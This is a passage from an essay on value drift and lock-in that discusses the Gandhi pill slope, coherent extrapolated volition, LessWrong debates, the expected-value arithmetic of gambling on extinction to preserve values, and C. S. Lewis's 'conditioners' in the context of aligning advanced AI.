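A person can also drift a long way without taking a step that looks alarming. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagined offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and knows that they would if he took it. But he accepts $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%, because he would still be a pacifist and the money could save lives.

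Gandhi gets the same offer after each pill. After sober thought, the original Gandhi might decide to stop at five, with $5 million and 95% of his pacifism. But the 95% version decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he thinks that falling to 90% would be no disaster. If every version tolerates a drop of up to five percentage points, the 90% version, now $10 million richer, will continue to 85%. After twenty such rounds, Gandhi has taken 100 pills, received $100 million and lost all his reluctance to murder.

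Each version of Gandhi was content with the next, but the original would have been horrified by the last. So it is not enough for each generation, or each year's self, to approve of its successor. However, the example is persuasive partly because the pills, which Gandhi takes for money, change him without giving him any reason to think differently about murder.

Alexander's remedy was to pick an arbitrary line and commit to it in advance. He called this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on obvious but arbitrary points. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend's role is much the same as that of the Russian's wife. A commenter suggested that Gandhi treat the slope as a single decision, since he can foresee that each later version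 of himself will reason as he does, so taking one pill means taking them all. Refusing every pill is safer if he doubts the fence will hold, but it means giving up $5 million that he could have had for a small change in his values.

### Extrapolation as a fixed standard

Protecting a person's present values from change also protects any mistakes in them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a site about AI alignment and mathematics, imagines ancient Greeks who have a powerful AI. They realize that people change their minds and that they may be wrong about some things. But they can't just tell the AI to compute what is "right", because it needs a question that it can actually compute. Someone today who gives an AI an off-the-cuff definition of liberal democratic values, and has to live with it a million years later, faces the same problem.

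The alternative is to specify a procedure for finding the answer. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed one, now usually known as CEV. (He wrote that his account should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that it had taken two days.) It relies on extrapolation, which means working out what people would value if they knew more and had thought for longer. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* sets it out, the AI does what people now living would want it to do if they met three conditions, and a fourth limits when it acts:

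1. They know everything the AI knows.
2. They can think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments.
3. They know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control or more ability to modify themselves.
4. The AI acts to the extent that most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things.

The last condition makes CEV a compromise between people, but the others can apply to one person. For the young Russian, the question becomes what he would want if he knew how giving away the land would turn out, had heard every argument about private property, and understood whether he loved the peasants or mainly loved being admired for his generosity. The answer might be to give them the land, or to found a bank for them. It would depend on who he is at 20, not on the tastes he happens to acquire by 50. CEV could therefore supply the "fixed idea" before anyone knows what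 it contains.

All this assumes that reflection reveals a person's values without altering them. Armstrong challenged this in a 2013 post, *Mahatma Armstrong*, where he saw no reason to trust even his own extrapolated volition. He imagined a series of future selves. Armstrong 1 wants to value other humans more. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals. Armstrong 3 wonders why he should value humans above animals. Later selves decide that the line between sentient and non-sentient things is also arbitrary, and then the line between living and non-living things. By the seventh step he values objects in general and dislikes their destruction.

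This chain is harder to dismiss than Gandhi's because nobody is paying Armstrong to change his values. Each step removes a distinction that looks arbitrary, which is how people often describe moral progress. The chain also undermines the test for telling learning from drift. If thinking can itself change a person's values, enough thought beforehand might close a gap only because their values drifted in the process.

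Readers disagreed about which step to forbid. One would have stopped Armstrong 1, arguing that "more altruism" is not a single direction of improvement and that someone who does not know what they are doing would need luck to get even the first few steps right. Another argued that the slide depends on sorting everything into things that matter and things that don't. If things matter in proportion to how sentient they are, a blurry boundary gives no reason to care about rocks. That reply stops this slide, but stopping the next one would take a general rule, and nobody in the exchange had a convincing one.

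Armstrong returned to the problem in February 2019 with *Would I think for ten thousand years?* Some proposals for safe AI hand decisions to an idealized version of a person who has had a very long time to think. Armstrong distinguished thinking that solves a specific problem from thinking that changes one's values. He was fairly comfortable with ten copies of himself spending a week each on ten theorems and returning proofs or counterexamples. But he thought that asking what a copy would do after ten thousand years of thinking about morality would "positively beg for value drift".

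Wei Dai asked why the copy could not spend its first few years working out how to prevent drift, and worried more that a person thinking alone for even that long would go crazy. Armstrong answered that he barely trusted himself to manage it. He said that researchers today get constant feedback from colleagues and the world around them, and that most people would immediately see the problem with locking a team in a house without internet for ten years. He thought they stopped noticing the problem when the house was in a simulation. Wei Dai replied that the real world would soon be quite alien too, so a well-designed virtual environment might be a safer place to think.

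Another commenter asked what the alternative was, since acting after less thought has its own risks. They proposed running many copies from slightly different starting points, for anything from a week to ten thousand years, and checking how far the copies agreed before looking at their answers. Agreement would help to rule out random drift, but not a slide like Armstrong's, which every copy might follow for the same reasons.

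Some people would rather an AI follow what humans want now. In *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, one participant said that present values must decide which future values an AI steers towards, and admitted that this had many downsides. The other expected extrapolating people's values to lead to much the same restraint, because the extrapolated values would probably include an objection to overriding present ones.

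### When people can rewrite what they want

Gordon Seidoh Worley thought there was nothing stable to protect. In *Let Values Drift*, a 2019 post collected under LessWrong's *Value Drift* entry, he argued that people talk about "having" values as though values were objects. On his account, a brain judges one thing after another as good, bad or neutral, and these judgements build up habits. A "value" is a pattern that someone later sees in those habits. He suspected that the wish to prevent drift comes from attachment to present values and fear of change. He would let committed altruists lose their altruism as their lives change, just as he would be troubled to see racists arrange incentives to stay racist despite the evidence.

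Someone who gives up racism because of evidence has learned something, and opponents of drift don't object to that. To distinguish learning from drift, a commenter contrasted a new moral argument, which can bring people closer to their idealized values, with a cosmic ray that alters the brain. Worley answered that idealized values were an even more confused notion than ordinary ones. The harshest reply took up his remark that altruists value altruism only because conditions in their lives caused them to. That is true of every value anyone has, so it cannot show which ones are worth keeping. The critic was happy to call their own values a lucky accident and keep acting on them. Worley's suspicion about fear is Nesov's diagnosis applied to the opposite side, and neither settles whether drift is acceptable. Even if values are only habits, future people's habits will still determine what kind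 of world they make.

In February 2026 Roger Dearnaley asked what would hold values steady if technology made them easy to edit. His post, *What's Your P(WEIRD)?*, assumes that developers succeed in building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, that pursues whatever humans want. Such an AI would soon give people ways to change their wants, including genetic engineering, highly persuasive media and drugs for every human drive. Because the AI would be following human wants while also helping to shape them, he compared this to fixing a weather vane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to drive wherever the vane points.

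Dearnaley feared that even if a majority endorsed each change on reflection, the sequence could end in values that bear no resemblance to ours. He put the chance at roughly 50%, which is a guess. He also rejected freezing the values of the early twenty-first century. That would be a form of lock-in, where one set of values keeps control for a very long time and can hardly change. One possible anchor was the likes and dislikes that nearly all humans inherit, but genetic engineering could alter those too. Another was to fix only a few abstract features of what makes human life worthwhile, though it is unclear whether anyone could identify them.

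Some readers thought that a well-aligned AI would solve the problem itself. One expected it to understand that people do not know in detail what they want, so it would not go along with whatever they said at each moment. Another wanted it to lock in terminal values immediately, arguing that new facts should change only people's views about means. Dearnaley doubted that human values divide neatly into ends and means, because evolution made us want for their own sake many things that were originally only means to reproduction.

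The choice of anchor depends partly on when the AI consults people. If it extrapolates once from people's wants, before anyone has edited them, later editing cannot change the standard, though a chain of reasoning like Armstrong's still could. If it keeps consulting people as they change, they are in Gandhi's position, with the AI giving them the pills that change what they want.

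## Many agents who each want their own values to last

People already disagree about what matters most, and anyone can use Nesov's argument to defend preserving their own values. The harshest comment under *Value Deathism* is about what would happen if everyone did. The commenter wished they could save a year's downvotes and use them all on the post, which they thought contained "the single most dangerous idea in the LessWrong memespace" (the ideas that circulate on the site). They were shocked that anyone would compare changing human values with the death of the universe. They wrote that life would be doomed if all intelligent life attached that much importance to its own values.

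The commenter first argued that an agent that cannot bear to lose its values will accept a greater danger of destroying all life for a given chance of preserving them. They thought this extra danger was too great to accept, since avoiding extinction will be hard enough even if everyone cooperates.

### How much risk the argument could justify

Some more invented numbers show how far this goes. Give a future that keeps your values a score of 100, a drifted future a score of d, and extinction a score of 0. An attempt at preservation succeeds with probability p, causes extinction with probability r, and otherwise leaves values to drift. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the attempt an expected score of

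100p + d(1 − p − r)

Doing nothing scores d, so the attempt is worth making if

r/p < (100 − d)/d

The left side is the ratio that worried the commenter, the risk of destroying everything divided by the chance of success.

| Score of the drifted future (d) | The attempt is worth making if r/p is below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.25 |
| 97 | 0.03 |

With d at 5, as in the earlier example of two futures, an attempt with a 5% chance of success would be worth making even if it had a 94% chance of killing everyone. With d at 80, a 40% chance of success would justify just under a 10% chance of killing everyone. These limits don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the scores, because they use only the ratio of the gap between preservation and drift to the gap between drift and extinction.

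The disagreement therefore depends largely on how bad drift is. Someone who believes that value is fragile will put d near 0, and can then accept very large risks without reasoning badly. Someone who sees drift as Hanson did in 2010, as acceptable if not ideal, will accept hardly any risk. An agent who expected the drifted future to be full of torture might even give that future a negative score, and would then prefer extinction to drift.

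Nesov could be right about the loss even if acting on his idea would be reckless. But the acceptable risk depends heavily on the low score he gives d, which he doesn't support. Raising d from 5 to 80 divides that risk by 76.

### Ten groups with ten sets of values

The table applies to one agent acting alone. The commenter thought the problem was worse when several agents have different values, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose there are ten groups, and each gives a score of 5 to the drifted future and to any future run by one of the other nine. Each group can make one attempt to secure its own values, with a 2% chance of success and a 20% chance of killing everyone. They take turns in random order until one succeeds, one kills everyone, or all ten have failed.

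A group that tries while the others hold back can expect a score of 5.9, more than the 5 it could expect if it held back too. If all ten try, the chance of extinction is 83% and each group can expect only about 1.6. Yet each group gains by trying, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone follows their own interest and ends up worse off than if they had all held back.

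All ten groups' own values would therefore lead them to welcome an enforceable agreement. If they promised not to try, each would get 5. If they divided the universe equally, and value is proportional to the space available, each would score 10 for its own tenth and 4.5 for the rest, or 14.5 in total. The commenter made much the same point without numbers, and thought that even an agent determined to spread its values should realize, on reflection, that forcing them on the universe would leave it dead, and should accept a compromise.

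They also suspected that the real purpose of CEV was to avoid such a compromise. This suspicion seems unfair, because CEV is a compromise among everyone now living, though it gives no say to anyone else.

A deal is less attractive to a group that expects to win by itself. With a 50% chance of success and no risk of extinction, it could expect 52.5 and would turn down the equal division. Another LessWrong commenter expected rational agents with conflicting values to build an AI that served a compromise between them, but only if they could build it together and stop each other from building one alone.

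The harsh commenter's second charge was that people who announce that they can value only agents who share their values become very difficult to cooperate with. Nesov's post does not go that far. Still, a group that publicly puts d at 5 tells its neighbours what gambles it might take with their lives, and they have reason to guard against it. Keeping quiet would not make the group less dangerous, and its neighbours would not know what to offer it. Cooperation depends more on whether the group will keep a bargain when it has a chance to win alone than on whether it announces its values.

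### Sharing values and acting on them

The commenter anticipated the reply that people can only value things by their own values. They accepted this, but pointed out that maximizing your values is different from wanting other agents to hold them. Some utility functions even give a higher score to worlds in which nobody else shares them. For example, a man who wants to own all the gold in the world does not want his neighbours to have the same ambition.

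Nesov can agree, because other people's values matter in his argument only if those people will be in charge. The commenter thought that a duty to spread one's values made sense only for an agent that expected to become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent challenges to its control. The opposite seems closer to the truth, since a ruler who lives forever and whom nobody can overthrow has little need for others to share his values, far less than parents who will die and leave the decisions to their children.

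This difference is why the commenter who called contentment with drift wrong by definition could still allow agents with changing preferences into an optimized future. The commenter had a singleton in mind. A singleton might prevent wars and reserve most galaxies for whatever its founders valued, while people in the other galaxies took up new religions or lost interest in art. Those people's values would change, but they would not decide what happened to the future as a whole.

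This shows that Nesov's position does not require everyone to think alike. But it will not satisfy people who object to the ruler. In comments on Yudkowsky's plans for AI, a commenter called Phil_Goetz6 did not think it good for "the utility functions of primates" to control the rest of time, even if the AI restricted people so subtly that they never noticed. The commenter also asked whether CEV could lead to a decision to abandon CEV. It seems it could, since people's extrapolated wishes might include wanting the AI to stop.

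The harsh commenter also complained that people talk about human values as one indivisible package, and proposed treating values more like genes. In kin selection, a gene can spread by making an animal sacrifice itself for enough close relatives, because the relatives carry many of the same genes. Similarly, an agent might give up its complete set of values to save several other sets that overlap with it.

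Whether that is a good trade again depends on d. If a future with half your values scores about 50, two such futures are worth as much as one that keeps all your values. If losing one critical value removes nearly all of a future's worth, each might score 5, and the trade would be a bad one.

The commenter extended the analogy, saying that spreading your values because your values want it is exactly like spreading your genes because your genes want it. People who use contraception can disregard what would spread their genes because they care about other things. The comparison fails because they would have nothing left to base a decision on if they disregarded everything they care about.

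### Who could hold values still?

The political measures Hanson warned against in 2010 were attempts to set up a world government "anytime soon". In the terms used above, he gave the drifted future a fairly high score and the attempt a high r, although the risks he had in mind presumably included war and tyranny as well as extinction. Because he objected only to attempts made "anytime soon", he could reach a different verdict if a safer method appears.

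Without some such method, perhaps nobody will choose the future. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. It produces more food per area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but no one could refuse farming on humanity's behalf.

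On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel drew on the same history to argue that while competition or random drift remains strong, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". In his view, people's values changed to a significant degree because technology and the economy had changed. He did not think that people had come to favour slavery and hierarchy first and then built farming societies to match.

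Nesov assumes that future agents will shape the world according to the values they hold at the time, but under strong competition they may not be able to. Descendants with exactly our values could still produce a world that we would all dislike, so preventing value drift would not be enough to save the future Nesov wants.

Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions:

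- A world government bans practices that bring economic or military advantage but that nobody wants.
- States or other groups coordinate well enough to prevent such practices without a common government.
- Defence becomes so much easier than attack that a community can ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are absent. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 21%. Assadi argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the conditions before they dismiss this possibility, but does not argue for any particular number.

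Competition is easy to underrate today because many people live far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to remove practices that put a society at a disadvantage. Assadi thinks these conditions may not last. If economic growth reaches a limit, population could catch up with wealth, and if technology stops changing, selection will have time to remove those practices.

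An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, and Assadi leaves open how bad it would be. Assadi also shares some of Hanson's caution, warning that attempts to stop competition from eroding our values might fail or increase other risks. But only one of the three conditions is a world government. A bargain like the one the ten groups could strike would count as a chosen future in Assadi's sense, even if it left every group partly dissatisfied.

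*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI could keep such a bargain, or any other set of values, in force for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Written constitutions leave later readers to guess what the founders would have said about new situations. An institution with AGI could store whole minds that hold the original values and consult them when such situations arise. Digital error correction would keep the copies accurate, and storing them in many places would protect them from accidents. AIs could also do all the institution's work, so it would not have to rely on human officials with desires of their own.

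The AIs might still drift as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them argue, or take a majority vote to cancel out random changes. If some line of thought kept altering the AIs' values, the institution could forbid it or, in the extreme case, halt progress in philosophy. That would prevent a slide like Armstrong's, but it would also keep the institution from discovering that its founders had made a mistake.

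The case depends on developers learning how to give AGI the values they intend, and on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Even then, the institution might meet a stronger alien civilization, and it would eventually run out of usable resources. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely, and allows that almost nobody may want to build one whose goals they could never change.

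If the argument is right, Hanson was too quick to call drift inevitable, but it doesn't follow that any one faction should try to stop it. A broad alliance would run much less risk of war than a group trying to impose its values on the rest. The score of 100 for success also assumes that the founders described their own values correctly. If they didn't, an institution that preserved their description for a million years could be a catastrophe.

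### Ruling people who do not exist yet

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis raised an objection that would apply even to a careful and broadly supported attempt. In *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses in another essay of the same series, Lewis imagined one age gaining the power to make its descendants whatever it pleases. He called the few people who would use this power "conditioners". Later generations might have wonderful machines, but they would be "weaker, not stronger", because the conditioners would have settled in advance how they used those machines.

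Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young. Lewis thought they used to pass on a moral law that they also had to obey, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. Conditioners who recognized no such law would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

Carlsmith takes the comparison seriously, because people who learn to align very powerful AI might be in nearly the conditioners' position. Even if everyone alive had a vote, they would be a tiny minority of the people affected. But he thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is far too broad. If there is no objective moral law, a father who teaches his daughter to share her toys is also imposing his own preferences, and Lewis would have to call him a poultry-keeper too. The father cannot avoid this by deferring to her values, because a small child does not yet have settled ones.

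Carlsmith also rejects the idea that an earlier generation's influence takes away a later one's freedom. Suppose you can create either Alice, who wants paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and you know that whoever you create will get a machine that can make either. You create Bob because you can predict that he will make joy. Carlsmith argues that Bob is as free as any of us. He can think for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he chooses joy because he loves it. His values had to come from somewhere, and he is as able to act on them as he would be if they had come from chance instead of your choice. This is a version of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. As with Sally and the boulder, you have not tampered with Alice's mind.

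Carlsmith still worries that conditioners could do terrible harm by ignoring an objective moral law, if one exists after all. He also doubts that the difference between creating someone and altering someone fully excuses what developers do when they train AIs.

The answer is convincing about how Bob comes into existence, but a lasting institution would also have to deal with him if he changed his mind. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, such an institution could stay in power by watching potential rivals closely enough to stop them building a competing institution or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. That would be using force against people who already exist and have their own values, whereas Carlsmith called Bob free partly because he was not in a cage.

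How serious this is depends on what the institution forbids. Governments already restrain people who try to overthrow them, and few would call it domination to ban weapons that could kill everyone. An institution that also banned philosophy or emigration would be much closer to what Lewis feared.
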